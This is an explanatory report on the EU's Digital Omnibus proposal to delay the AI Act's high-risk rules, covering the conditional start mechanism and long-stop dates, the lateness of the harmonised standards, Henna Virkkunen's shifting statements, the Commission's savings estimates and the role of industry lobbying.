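# The EU's Digital Omnibus and the delay to the AI Act's high-risk rules

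## What did the Commission propose in November 2025?

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" AI systems, the first of which were due to start in August 2026. The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few practices, puts duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, and allows high-risk systems on the market only if they meet requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, but most of its rules start later.

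The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), numbered COM(2025) 836, is known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. (An omnibus is a single EU act that amends many existing provisions.) It was part of a larger digital package, described in Niestadt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) for the European Parliament's research service, that also included a proposal on data and cybersecurity law. Under the AI proposal, the high-risk rules would start to apply after the Commission found that companies had enough help to comply with them, or by a set latest date if it made no such finding. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) later kept the delay but replaced this mechanism with fixed dates.

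### The original timetable and the two routes to high-risk status

Article 113 of the AI Act originally set four start dates, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, *Article 113*. The definitions and bans applied from 2 February 2025. The rules for general-purpose models, the governance bodies and most of the penalty provisions followed on 2 August 2025. The general start date was 2 August 2026, but the rules for one group of high-risk systems would not apply until 2 August 2027.

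The way a system was classified as high-risk determined which of the last two dates applied to it. The European Commission's *Article 6*, the official online text of the classification rule, gives two ways a system can qualify as high-risk.

One way a system can be high-risk is through Annex III, a list of uses that includes recruitment, education, credit and policing. A system is normally high-risk if its maker intends it for a use on the list. The European Commission's *Employment* page gives the example of a tool that compares CVs with a job description and shows the recruiter a "top 5". The tool is high-risk even though the recruiter can overrule the ranking, because its scores are a primary input to the decision. Software that only schedules the interviews is not high-risk, because Article 6(3) exempts Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform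 a narrow procedural task. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people.

The other route is through Annex I, a list of EU product laws on lifts, toys, machinery, medical devices and other goods. An AI system is high-risk by this route if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and an outside body must assess the product before sale. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* gives the example of a lift in which an AI system times the closing of the doors and detects obstacles. Even if the maker only wanted an efficient lift, the system is a safety component because a malfunction could injure someone.

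The high-risk rules were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2027. The duties are broadly the same for both and fall mainly on the provider, the company that develops a system and markets it under its own name. A provider must run a risk management process, control the quality of its training and test data, write technical documentation, build in automatic logging and give customers usable instructions. The system must allow human oversight and be suitably accurate, robust and secure against attack. The provider also needs a quality management system and, before sale, a conformity assessment, which is a formal check against all these requirements. The provider does this check itself for some systems, but a notified body, an officially approved independent organisation, must do it for others. Deployers, the organisations that use the systems,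 have fewer duties.

### How a standard makes a legal duty testable

The requirements are deliberately general. For example, the Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but gives no figure. A company with CV-ranking software cannot tell from the law alone whether it should count wrongly rejected candidates, what sample it should use, or whether it should count men and women separately.

EU product law has dealt with this problem since 1985 by limiting legislation to "essential requirements" and leaving the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, according to the European Ombudsman. For the AI Act, the Commission asked two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to cover ten areas. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists these areas, which include risk management, datasets, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.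 A standard on accuracy can specify how a provider chooses a measure for its type of system, how it runs the test, and what it must record and justify. Because no single error rate could suit both a recruitment tool and a medical scanner, much of the content will probably be procedures, which a company can follow and an inspector can check, rather than numbers.

Harmonised standards are voluntary, but following one has a legal benefit. Under *Article 40*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a system that conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the Act's requirements once the standard has been cited in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. The European Commission explains that in practice this moves the burden of proof, so an authority that doubts the system has to show that it falls short. The presumption applies only to the requirements the standard covers, so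 a company that follows a standard on logging gets no presumption on data quality. The Commission also has to review a finished standard against the Act and have it cited before the presumption applies. In November 2025 the high-risk requirements still lacked harmonised standards, which was one of the Commission's main reasons for proposing a delay.

As a fallback, Article 41 of the Act lets the European Commission adopt common specifications if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, or produce standards that deal poorly with fundamental rights or depart from the request. It may do so only if the Official Journal has cited no suitable standard and is not expected to cite one within a reasonable period. Common specifications carry the same presumption of conformity as the standards would. A provider that follows Commission guidelines must still prove that it complies,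 because the guidelines only explain how the Commission understands the law.

### The proposed Article 113, step by step

The proposal added a new point to Article 113 covering Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. These sections contain the classification rules, the requirements, and the obligations of providers and deployers.

The first step was a decision by the Commission confirming that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available. Six months after that decision the rules would apply to Annex III systems, and twelve months after it to Annex I systems. Behind this stood two long-stop dates, 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. They took over if the Commission made no decision, or made it so late that the six or twelve months would run past them. With D as the date of the decision:

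- Annex III start = the earlier of D + 6 months and 2 December 2027
- Annex I start = the earlier of D + 12 months and 2 August 2028

Take a CV-ranking tool, and a piece of diagnostic software that needs an outside assessment under EU medical device law. The results for several decision dates are these:

| Date of Commission decision | Recruitment tool (Annex III) | Medical device (Annex I) |
|---|---|---|
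| 1 March 2027 | 1 September 2027 | 1 March 2028 |
| 1 July 2027 | 2 December 2027 (long-stop) | 1 July 2028 |
| 1 September 2027 | 2 December 2027 (long-stop) | 2 August 2028 (long-stop) |
| No decision | 2 December 2027 (long-stop) | 2 August 2028 (long-stop) |
| *Original AI Act* | *2 August 2026* | *2 August 2027* |

A Commission decision on 1 September 2027 would not have brought the rules forward. Six months later is 1 March 2028, after the long-stop date for Annex III systems, and twelve months later is 1 September 2028, after the long-stop date for Annex I systems. To bring the rules forward, the Commission would have had to decide before 2 June 2027 for Annex III systems and before 2 August 2027 for Annex I systems. The longest possible delay was sixteen months for the recruitment tool and twelve for the medical device.

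In its announcement, *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025), the European Commission promised companies that they would have to apply the high-risk rules only "once the necessary support tools and standards are in place". The legal text did not fully keep that promise, because the rules would start on the long-stop dates whether or not anything was in place. They could also start earlier without any harmonised standards. Recital 22 of the proposal (recitals are numbered paragraphs that precede the articles and give the reasons for them) says the support "may include" harmonised standards, common specifications and Commission guidelines, but the article itself requires none of the three. The Commission could therefore have based its decision on common specifications, or on guidelines alone. The proposal's explanatory memorandum lists about a dozen sets of guidance that the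 Commission was already preparing.

The difference matters to providers because a decision based on guidelines would have started the six months without giving anyone a presumption of conformity. The law firm Cooley pointed out in its briefing on the proposal, *EU AI Act*, that there was no clear test for "adequate", and advised companies to plan for the delay but also to model an early start. The EU's two data protection bodies, the EDPB and the EDPS, questioned whether a moveable deadline undermines legal certainty, according to Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*.

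The criticism seems fair, because companies could not have known whether an early decision would come. The proposal set no criteria for one and no date by which the Commission had to consider it. But companies would always have known the last possible date, and an early decision would have left them at least six months to prepare. A more immediate risk was that Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, would not adopt the proposal before 2 August 2026, in which case the original rules would start on schedule.

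### Systems already on the market

The AI Act's start date also separates new systems from existing ones. Under the original rule, as recorded in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*, the Act applied to a high-risk system already on the market or in service before 2 August 2026 only if its design changed significantly from that date on. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities had to comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

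The proposal left the public-authority deadline alone but widened this existing-systems exemption in two ways. First, under Recital 21's interpretation, "system" meant the model as a whole rather than each copy sold. If a provider had lawfully put at least one unit on the market before the start date, it could market later units of the same type and model without new obligations or certification, as long as the design stayed the same. For example, if the Commission made no decision, a company that sold its first CV-ranking licence in November 2027 could have kept selling the same version to private employers in 2029 or 2035 without ever meeting the high-risk requirements.

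Cooley called this a significant divergence from the treatment of hardware, and expected it to encourage companies to launch products ahead of the deadline. It is less clear how firmly this reading would have held, because a recital guides the interpretation of a law but creates no rule of its own. DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's trade association, asked legislators in *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) to move the clause into the operative text. Recital 21 also didn't settle how to treat software that gets a small update every month, because it made the exemption depend on an unchanged design but required full compliance only after a "significant" change.

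The delay also widened the exempt group. The proposed Article 111(2) replaced 2 August 2026 with the date on which the high-risk chapter would start to apply under Article 113, so the group would also include new products released during the postponement. If the Commission made no decision, Annex III systems would have had up to sixteen more months to qualify.

For Annex I systems the shift was probably larger than the delay. The original cut-off of 2 August 2026 applied to them too, a full year before their own rules began. A medical device that first went on sale in March 2027 would have missed the cut-off and had to comply from August 2027. Under the proposal the same device would have been exempt, because the cut-off could move as far as 2 August 2028. The start date moved by twelve months at most, and the cut-off by up to twenty-four. That is how Inside Privacy, the blog of the law firm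 Covington, understood the text. Abreu Advogados' *Opinion on the Proposed Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* mentions only December 2027 as the new cut-off, and so does Reed Smith. Covington's reading fits the wording better, since the proposed clause points to Article 113 and Article 113 would have had a separate date for each group. (The device would in either case have remained subject to medical device law.)

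The timing of the Commission's decision on compliance support could therefore determine whether the rules ever applied to a product. For example, if the Commission had made its decision on 1 March 2027, the rules would have started on 1 September, and a recruitment tool first sold that October would have had to comply. Without a decision, the tool would have been exempt for as long as its design stayed the same. Reed Smith notes that the EDPB and the EDPS had objected to exempting existing systems as early as 2021, when the AI Act was still a proposal.

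### The other amendments

The rest of the proposal made smaller changes to the AI Act. Companies would no longer have to ensure that staff have sufficient "AI literacy", and the Commission and member states would encourage such training instead. A provider that judged its Annex III system not to be high-risk would no longer have to register it in the EU database but would still have to document its reasons. The AI Office, the Commission's supervisory unit, would gain sole authority over AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. It would also gain sole authority over systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same provider, except those in Annex I products. Providers and deployers of any AI system could process sensitive personal data, under safeguards, to detect and correct bias. Generative AI systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 would have until 2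 February 2027 to mark their output as AI-generated. The Commission estimated that the whole proposal could save €297 million to €433 million. It did not carry out an impact assessment, arguing that the amendments were technical and left no policy options worth comparing.

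## Why did Henna Virkkunen come to support a delay?

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for Tech Sovereignty, Security and Democracy, is responsible for the AI Act. Her stated reason for a delay was that companies would not have technical standards in time. In September 2025 she still opposed a delay. But since June she had made the original timetable conditional on the standards being ready, and in October the standards bodies set a target date for finishing them that fell after the first high-risk rules were due to start.

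### Her statements from June 2025 onwards

On 6 June 2025 the EU's digital ministers met in Luxembourg and discussed whether to "stop the clock", the Brussels phrase for postponing obligations already enacted. Virkkunen told them that "we should not rule out postponing some parts of the AI Act" if the standards and guidelines were late, the civil society project CADE reported in *EU tech chief Virkkunen opens door to AI act implementation delays* (2025). She also warned against compromising legal certainty, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU’s Virkkunen doesn't 'rule out' postponing parts of the AI Act*.

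Four weeks later, the Commission seemed to rule out a delay. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told a press conference on 4 July, "There is no grace period. There is no pause," according to Reuters' *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (2025). He argued that the law itself set the deadlines, which was correct, since the Commission can't suspend a regulation and only Parliament and the Council can change its dates. The next deadline, in August 2025, was for general-purpose models, as IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline* pointed out, but Regnier's refusal covered the whole Act.

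On 23 September, Virkkunen also opposed a delay, according to *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters* (Bertuzzi, 2025). She added that the standards had to be ready in time and national authorities had to be in place. By then, the Commission was already considering a "stop the clock" proposal for November or December.

In June Virkkunen had treated legal certainty as a reason to be careful about postponement, but by 11 November she was giving it as a reason to amend the law. She told Euronews at a conference in Lisbon that there were no standards yet and that "they need to be ready one year before the next phase", which was due in August 2026. The Commission was therefore considering how to give industry legal certainty without them, though she would not say whether this meant a formal pause (Kroet, *EU tech chief eyes AI Act amendments to create legal certainty*).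 The Commission presented the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November.

The Commission's reasoning has since stayed the same. After Parliament and the Council agreed on the amendments on 7 May 2026, the Commission replied in writing, under Virkkunen's portfolio, to the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body. The extension was meant to align the high-risk rules with the availability of standards and other support, according to the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Commission added that the postponement "must remain clearly limited in time", so that central parts of the Act would not stay inapplicable indefinitely.

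Virkkunen set much the same condition in June, September and November, so her position changed less than it seems. Between September and November, it became clear that the standards would not be ready by August 2026. In mid-October, CEN and CENELEC, the two bodies writing them, adopted emergency measures but still aimed to finish only in the last quarter of 2026.

This explains much, but not all, of the timing. *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the two bodies warned in April 2025 that the work would probably run into 2026. By 23 September they had also missed their August deadline, and less than a year remained before the rules began. Virkkunen could have reached the same conclusion then that she reached in November. Companies and several governments were pressing for a delay throughout these months, and her public statements alone cannot show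 how much that pressure influenced her.

### The case for waiting

The strongest argument for a delay is the cost of complying without a standard. A company can do it, but it has to work out for itself what the Act's general requirements mean in practice and persuade an authority that it got them right. For example, the provider of a CV-ranking tool might choose a measure of accuracy, test the tool and write up the results, then find a few months later that the European standard uses another method. It would then have to repeat the work or defend its own choice without a presumption of conformity.

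The *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which sets out the evidence for the proposal, adds that in certain cases providers may assess their own systems if they follow harmonised standards, but must pay an outside body if there are no standards. Of the systems listed in Annex III, only biometric ones may need an outside assessment.

Many member states also missed the 2 August 2025 deadline to name their national authorities and notify the Commission of their rules on penalties. Some of these authorities approve the notified bodies that carry out assessments. A country without such an authority can't approve any notified bodies, so a company there may have to wait or go to another member state. The two delays made each other worse, because missing standards would send more companies to notified bodies while late authorities meant fewer of those bodies were available.

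A year's lead also makes practical sense because some of the requirements affect how a company builds its system, including how it collects training data and what the software logs. A provider that first sees the standard a month before the deadline may have to rebuild a finished product.

Finally, the Commission said in its proposal that it did not expect the amendments to alter the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because the requirements and the range of regulated systems stayed the same. The staff working document, however, concedes that applying the rules later could delay the benefits for fundamental rights. It calls this proportionate because the alternative might be rules that were unworkable or extremely costly.

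The claim that nothing changes is true of products that first go on sale after the new start date, but not of those launched during the postponement, which the exemption for existing systems could keep outside the rules.

The argument about national authorities also fits the proposal poorly. Recital 22 gives their late appointment as a reason for the delay, but it doesn't include working authorities among the support measures it lists as possible grounds for starting the rules. So the Commission could have started the rules while some countries still had no authority to enforce them.

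### What happened to the standards

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act was final, and set a deadline of April 2025. The two bodies gave the work to JTC 21, a joint committee they had set up in 2021. Its participants come from industry, small companies, universities and civil society groups.

They missed the April deadline. In June 2025 the Commission updated its request to match the final text of the Act and extended the deadline to 31 August, which the standards bodies also missed, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). (A timeline in a working paper of the Council of the EU gives the new deadline as August 2026, but the Commission's staff working document confirms August 2025.)

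The Commission bears some responsibility for this timetable. The final Act appeared in the Official Journal in July 2024, but the Commission did not update its request until eleven months later, leaving the experts less than three months to deliver. They had already been working from the earlier request, but few people can have expected them to meet the August deadline. Even if they had met it, companies would have had eleven months before the Annex III rules began, slightly less than the year Virkkunen later said they needed.

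In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC changed the procedure. Normally working groups write a draft, national members and others comment on it in a public stage called the Enquiry, and a formal vote follows. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes two shortcuts:

- A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive them for information and final comments.
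- If a draft got a positive result at the Enquiry, the bodies would skip the formal vote and publish it. They would deal with any comments from the Enquiry in the next version.

The second shortcut means a standard could take effect with known criticisms unanswered. CEN and CENELEC called the measures exceptional and temporary, and stressed that the Enquiry would stay open to all national members and stakeholders. But the standards are not purely technical. One on data quality, for example, may influence which forms of discrimination a provider looks for. Access to the drafting was still an issue a year later. On 27 November 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to improve it (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

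The first standard from this work was EN 18286, on quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Official Journal cited it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It gave companies a presumption of conformity only from 14 October. On 21 October it was still the only published standard for the high-risk rules, and the European Parliamentary Research Service listed the rest as in development.

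EN 18286 has a narrow scope, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says "This standard changes everything." The standard supports Article 17 of the Act, on quality management systems, and covers areas such as governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. The company with the CV-ranking tool can use it to organise its work, but still has no harmonised standard for testing whether the tool is accurate enough or whether its training data are suitable.

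Virkkunen was right that the standards would not be ready in time. If the rules had started on 2 August 2026, providers of Annex III systems would have had no harmonised standard with legal effect until ten weeks later, when the first would have arrived. Parliament and the Council accepted the point, and recital 2 of the final regulation, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, again refers to the delayed preparation of standards.

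Even with the delay, Virkkunen's own test of a year's lead between the standards and the rules is harder to meet. The Annex III rules now start on 2 December 2027, so the standards would have to be ready by 2 December 2026. The standards bodies are aiming for the last quarter of 2026, so publication could come as late as the end of December. Review and citation then take more time. EN 18286 was cited about three months after it was adopted. At that pace, a standard adopted at the end of December would gain legal effect around the end of March 2027, eight months before the Annex III rules start. Providers of Annex I systems, whose rules start on 2 August 2028, would have about sixteen months.

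### Were the missing standards a good enough reason?

Harmonised standards are voluntary, so the high-risk rules could have applied without them. The Commission conceded this in its staff working document, but argued that compliance would cost more, especially for small companies with few lawyers, and that national authorities would have to supervise systems without a clear benchmark. This argument is reasonable, but it justifies the delay by cost rather than legal necessity, so its strength depends on how large the extra cost would have been.

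The Commission could also have tried to write common specifications. The missed deadline of August 2025 met one of the conditions for using that power. But the standards bodies were promising delivery in 2026, so it was debatable whether the Commission could claim that no suitable standards were expected within a reasonable period. It would also have had less than a year to draft technical rules that a large committee of specialists had failed to finish in more than two years. Common specifications might have filled the most serious gaps, but they probably could not have replaced the whole set of standards by August 2026.

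Critics can also point out that the Commission itself was late. Article 6(5) of the Act required it to publish guidelines on high-risk classification, with practical examples, by 2 February 2026. These guidelines matter because a company first has to know whether its system is high-risk. They were still a draft when the law firm Arthur Cox described them on 17 June 2026, less than seven weeks before the original start date.

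This failure came after the proposal, so it doesn't undermine the reasons Virkkunen gave in November 2025. If anything, it strengthened the practical case for a delay, because companies lacked the guidelines as well as the standards. But it makes it harder to blame the standards bodies alone. It also exposes a problem with the proposed mechanism. The Commission's own guidelines could count as support for companies, and the Commission would have decided whether that support was adequate, so it could have delayed the rules, up to the long-stop dates, by finishing its own work late.

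The proposal also allowed less time than Virkkunen had called for in Lisbon. She had asked for standards to be available a year before the rules began. Eight days later, the Commission proposed that the rules for Annex III systems begin only six months after it decided that enough support was available. Recital 22 explains the twelve-month period for Annex I systems by the difference between the original start dates, but it doesn't explain why the period for Annex III systems is six months.

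The six-month period was too short if companies really need at least a year. It could be defended on the grounds that it ran from the Commission's decision, not from the publication of the standards. Companies could start work once a standard, or even its public draft, appeared, and the Commission could wait before making its decision, but nothing in the proposal required it to. If six months is enough, standards published by early February 2026 would have been in time for the original date, although none was ready by then either.

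### The evidence on savings

The Commission said it skipped an impact assessment, the study of alternatives and their effects that normally accompanies major EU proposals, because it had no real options to compare. That is hard to accept for the delay, since the Commission could have compared a fixed postponement with a conditional one, or different lengths of delay. Another option was to start the duties on time and postpone only the fines. According to Kroet, drafts with a one-year grace period for fines were circulating before the proposal came out.

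In place of an impact assessment, the staff working document offers an estimate of savings. It divides the total of €297.2 million to €433.2 million among the separate changes, including the delay:

| Change | Estimated saving per year |
|---|---|
| Dropping the duty to ensure staff AI literacy | €222.75 million |
| Delaying the high-risk rules | €68–204 million |
| Moving some supervision to the AI Office | €3.7 million |
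| Simpler documentation for mid-sized companies | €2.5 million |
| Dropping registration of exempt systems | €0.15 million |

The delay therefore accounts for between 23% and 47% of the total. The largest saving comes from the change to AI literacy, which is unrelated to standards.

The European Commission based its figure for the delay on its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act. That study put the cost of the high-risk duties at no more than €100 million to €500 million a year, plus about €100 million for verification, assuming that standards existed. The Commission estimated that costs would be 34% higher without standards, which adds €68 million to the lower total of €200 million and €204 million to the upper total of €600 million.

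The 34% comes from a survey in September 2025 of companies in the AI Pact, a group that had promised to meet some of the Act's requirements early. The Commission received 44 responses, nearly half of them from companies with more than 750 employees. Asked what would happen without standards or similar tools, 20% of respondents expected costs to rise by more than 80%, 13.33% expected a rise of 50–80%, and 26.67% a rise of 20–50%. The others gave no figure. The average appears to use 80% for the first group and the midpoint of the range for the other two:

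0.20 × 80% + 0.1333 × 65% + 0.2667 × 35% ≈ 34%

This method counts the remaining 40% of respondents as expecting no increase. Leaving them out would raise the average to about 57%, so the estimate is cautious in this respect. But it rests on very few answers. Respondents could choose which sections to fill in, so at most 44 answered this one, and the percentages fit only a group of 15 or 30. The 20% who expected the steepest rise were therefore three or six companies. All the respondents were predicting the cost of rules that did not yet apply, and companies facing those rules had an interest in giving a high estimate.

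The saving is also temporary, although it is expressed as an annual figure. Companies avoid the extra cost of complying without standards, so the saving lasts only for the period when the rules would have applied before the standards were ready. For Annex III systems, the delay is sixteen months at most. If important standards are still missing in December 2027, companies will face the same extra cost then.

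## How far did industry lobbying shape the delay?

European companies and US technology firms asked for a delay months before the Commission proposed one. The proposal linked the delay to the availability of standards, and two large trade associations had requested something similar. But those associations wanted more time than the proposal gave them, and the Commission left out much of what Meta and European chief executives had sought. Lobbying probably made the Commission more willing to postpone the high-risk rules outright instead of choosing narrower relief. It is harder to say whether lobbying was decisive, because the standards were late anyway and several governments also wanted changes.

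### What the companies asked for

On 3 July 2025, the heads of 46 European companies and associations called for a two-year "clock-stop" on the AI Act, according to heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation*. The EU AI Champions Initiative, a business campaign to speed up the use of AI in Europe, hosts their open letter. The signatories wanted the pause to cover both the high-risk rules due in August 2026 and the rules for general-purpose models, which were a month away. They argued that companies needed time to comply while work on standards and guidelines continued. They also wanted the EU to use the two years to simplify the rules before they applied.

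The list of signatories has since grown to 58 and includes manufacturers such as Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and Philips. It also includes BNP Paribas, the retailer Carrefour, the HR software company Personio and two developers of general-purpose models, Mistral and Black Forest Labs. *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) also listed Siemens, but the signatory was Siemens Energy, a separate company. According to Techzine's *CEOs of Siemens and SAP*, Siemens chief executive Roland Busch refused to sign a letter asking for postponement because he felt it didn't go far enough.

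No large US technology company signed the letter. Until then, heise online noted, mainly those companies had lobbied against the Act, so the letter made the campaign look more European. But General Catalyst, a US venture capital firm, leads the initiative behind the letter. Still, many of the signatories had their own reasons to worry about the high-risk rules. Philips makes medical equipment, while Personio works in recruitment and BNP Paribas in credit, both of which are on the Annex III list.

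Discussion of a delay predated the letter. Virkkunen had told ministers four weeks earlier that the EU should not rule out postponing parts of the Act, and the signatories welcomed "recent discussions" about doing so. The letter brought no quick result. Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reported that the Commission was not opening the door to a general grace period "at this stage".

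The US companies set out their demands in October, when the Commission was collecting views for the omnibus. Meta (2025) asked the Commission to pause the implementation and enforcement of the whole Act "so that it may be reformed". Meta mainly wanted the EU to remove the rules for general-purpose models, but it also called the high-risk framework disproportionate. It cited in support the European chief executives who had asked for a moratorium.

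Google seems to have wanted something narrower. An unsigned submission from the same month, *Call for evidence Digital Omnibus* (2025), contains passages that campaigners later quoted as Google's. It recommends "targeted, strategic simplifications" instead of an overhaul. It calls for the Commission to publish its classification guidelines for high-risk systems well before February 2026 "and/or defer the deadline". It also calls for at least six months between the final code of practice and the start of the transparency obligations.

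The two trade associations wanted the length of the delay to depend on when compliance aids were ready. CCIA Europe (2025), whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, wanted implementation to start at least 12 months after the relevant guidance, codes of practice or technical standards became available. DIGITALEUROPE, which represents large US technology companies as well as European ones, wanted the high-risk rules to start at least 12 months after the harmonised standards were published.

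Smaller European companies made a similar case. The European AI Forum, an association that had also signed the July letter, argued in its *Digital Omnibus Simplification Package* (2025) that the standards were unlikely to be fully available in time.

### What they got

| Who asked | Demand | Commission proposal, 19 November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| European chief executives | Two-year pause for high-risk and general-purpose rules | Up to 16 months for Annex III and 12 for Annex I; no pause for general-purpose rules |
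| CCIA Europe | Start at least 12 months after guidance, codes or standards | Start 6 or 12 months after a decision that support is adequate, with long-stop dates |
| DIGITALEUROPE | High-risk rules at least 12 months after harmonised standards | The same, but the decision could rest on guidelines alone |
| Meta | Pause the whole Act and reform it | No general pause; the general-purpose regime stays |

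The proposal most closely matches CCIA Europe's request. Both made the start of the rules depend on a broad group of compliance aids, in which guidance could take the place of standards, and both allowed 12 months for Annex I systems. But the proposal allowed only six months for Annex III systems, half of what the associations wanted, and it included a long-stop date, which neither association had requested. On the day of the proposal, CCIA Europe welcomed "more realistic timelines" but objected that an early decision could leave companies with only six to 12 months to comply.

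The importance of the long-stop date, which looks like a large concession by industry, depended on when the standards arrived. If the last standard had come out on 31 December 2026, the end of CEN and CENELEC's target period, the Annex III rules would have started on 31 December 2027 at the earliest under DIGITALEUROPE's formula. Under the Commission's proposal, they would have started by 2 December 2027, only four weeks sooner.

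The difference would have been much greater if publication of the standards had slipped again, to the end of June 2028. DIGITALEUROPE's formula would then have started the rules at the end of June 2029, almost nineteen months after the Commission's latest date. If the Commission had found the support adequate early, on 31 December 2026, the rules would have started at the end of June 2027, half a year before DIGITALEUROPE wanted.

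A long-stop date also guarded against a conflict of interest, since companies supply many of the experts who write the standards. Civil society groups had raised industry's role in July 2025, in the *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025). EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, counted 52 experts, academics and organisations behind the letter. They found it "especially regrettable" that parts of industry were using late standards to argue for delay, given industry's own part in the process. Their complaint is not evidence that anyone worked slowly on purpose, and the Commission's late update of its request is a simpler explanation for some of the lost time. But under the associations' formula, every month of slow drafting would have postponed the rules by another month, with no limit.

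Not all of industry wanted the deadlines linked to standards. In January 2026 AFME, a lobby group for banks and other financial firms, asked for a fixed delay to December 2027 in its paper *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*. The link also had support beyond industry. The European Economic and Social Committee, which includes employers, trade unions and other civil society groups, recommended aligning the deadlines with the availability of standards and the capacity of notified bodies.

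### The Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl study

The most detailed public case that lobbying shaped the package is *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (January 2026), by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two organisations that campaign against corporate influence on politics. It compares each of the Commission's proposed amendments with the demands that large technology companies and their associations had made in consultation responses, lobby letters and other papers.

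On the delay, they quote CCIA Europe, DIGITALEUROPE and Meta. They conclude that a year-long lobby campaign by the technology industry and the Trump administration "has clearly paid off". They add that delay is a familiar lobbying tactic because it gives companies time to seek further cuts to a law. Meta said openly in its submission that it wanted a pause to make reform possible, which supports this point.

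Their method shows that companies asked for a delay before the Commission proposed one, but not that the Commission acted because they asked. Anyone who accepted that companies needed standards to comply might also have decided to wait for the standards and then allow some time to use them. A match between what companies requested and what the Commission proposed is better evidence of influence when it concerns a detail that the official reason doesn't explain.

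The study gives such an example from elsewhere in the AI Act amendments. Dot Europe, another technology association, asked that providers no longer have to register a system if they could justify treating it as not high-risk. The proposal dropped this duty, and missing standards do not explain why. Even here, the Commission could have reached the idea independently, because the whole package was meant to remove paperwork.

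The study also makes industry look more successful than it was, because it lists only the demands that succeeded. The October submission attributed to Google asked for an increase from 10^25 to 10^26 operations in the computing threshold above which the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk". The proposal left the threshold unchanged, and CCIA Europe complained about that. Companies also failed to get the changes they wanted to the Act's wording on copyright outside the EU. A fuller test would collect all the demands, including those of groups that opposed the delay, and count how many the Commission accepted from each side.

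Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also estimate that the digital industry spends €151 million a year on EU lobbying, up by about a third in two years from €113 million in 2023. These figures cover all the industry's EU lobbying, so they don't show how much was spent on the AI Act. But they show that the companies asking for a delay belonged to an industry that could afford to press its case repeatedly and through several organisations at once.

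The study's meeting counts concern a later stage. Meta had met 38 times with members of the European Parliament from three groups that the study classes as far right, compared with one such meeting in the whole previous term. The omnibus was a priority in these meetings, but they are weak evidence about a text that the Commission drafted. The study refers to a November 2025 article by Corporate Europe Observatory on the Commission's own contacts with industry.

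The Business and Human Rights Centre, which collects companies' replies to such allegations, invited the companies and associations named in the study to respond. Google, Meta and Microsoft did not respond.

### From the leaked draft to the final proposal

Drafts leaked in early November 2025 suggest that the delay to the high-risk rules entered the text late. The law firm CMS summarised one on 10 November in *LEAKED* (2025) and listed no delay for high-risk systems. The same day, the news service Table.Media reported that the draft contained no "stop-the-clock" for the AI Act. The main relief on timing in the draft CMS summarised was for generative AI. Providers with systems already on the market would get a year to add machine-readable marks to their output, and penalties for breaching that duty would start only on 2 August 2027.

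The *Financial Times* had described the draft differently a few days earlier. Its report, which The Irish Times reprinted as *EU set to water down landmark AI Act* (2025), mentioned a one-year grace period for companies that broke the rules on the highest-risk uses of AI. But the passage it quoted from the draft concerned generative AI systems already on the market, which fits CMS's summary. The newspaper may have conflated the high-risk rules with those for generative AI, or it may have seen another version of the draft.

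A leaked draft from shortly before the Commission presented the package contained the longer delay. It moved the high-risk rules to December 2027, citing the difficulty of establishing standards, according to Newswav's *France, Germany support simplification push for digital rules*. The final text of 19 November kept December 2027 as the latest start date for the rules on Annex III systems.

Meanwhile, the relief for generative AI shrank. Existing systems got six months of relief instead of a year, and the general freeze on penalties until August 2027 disappeared, according to Slaughter and May's *AI Act changes*. So the last changes did not all favour industry. Companies got a much larger concession on high-risk systems and a smaller one on marking AI output.

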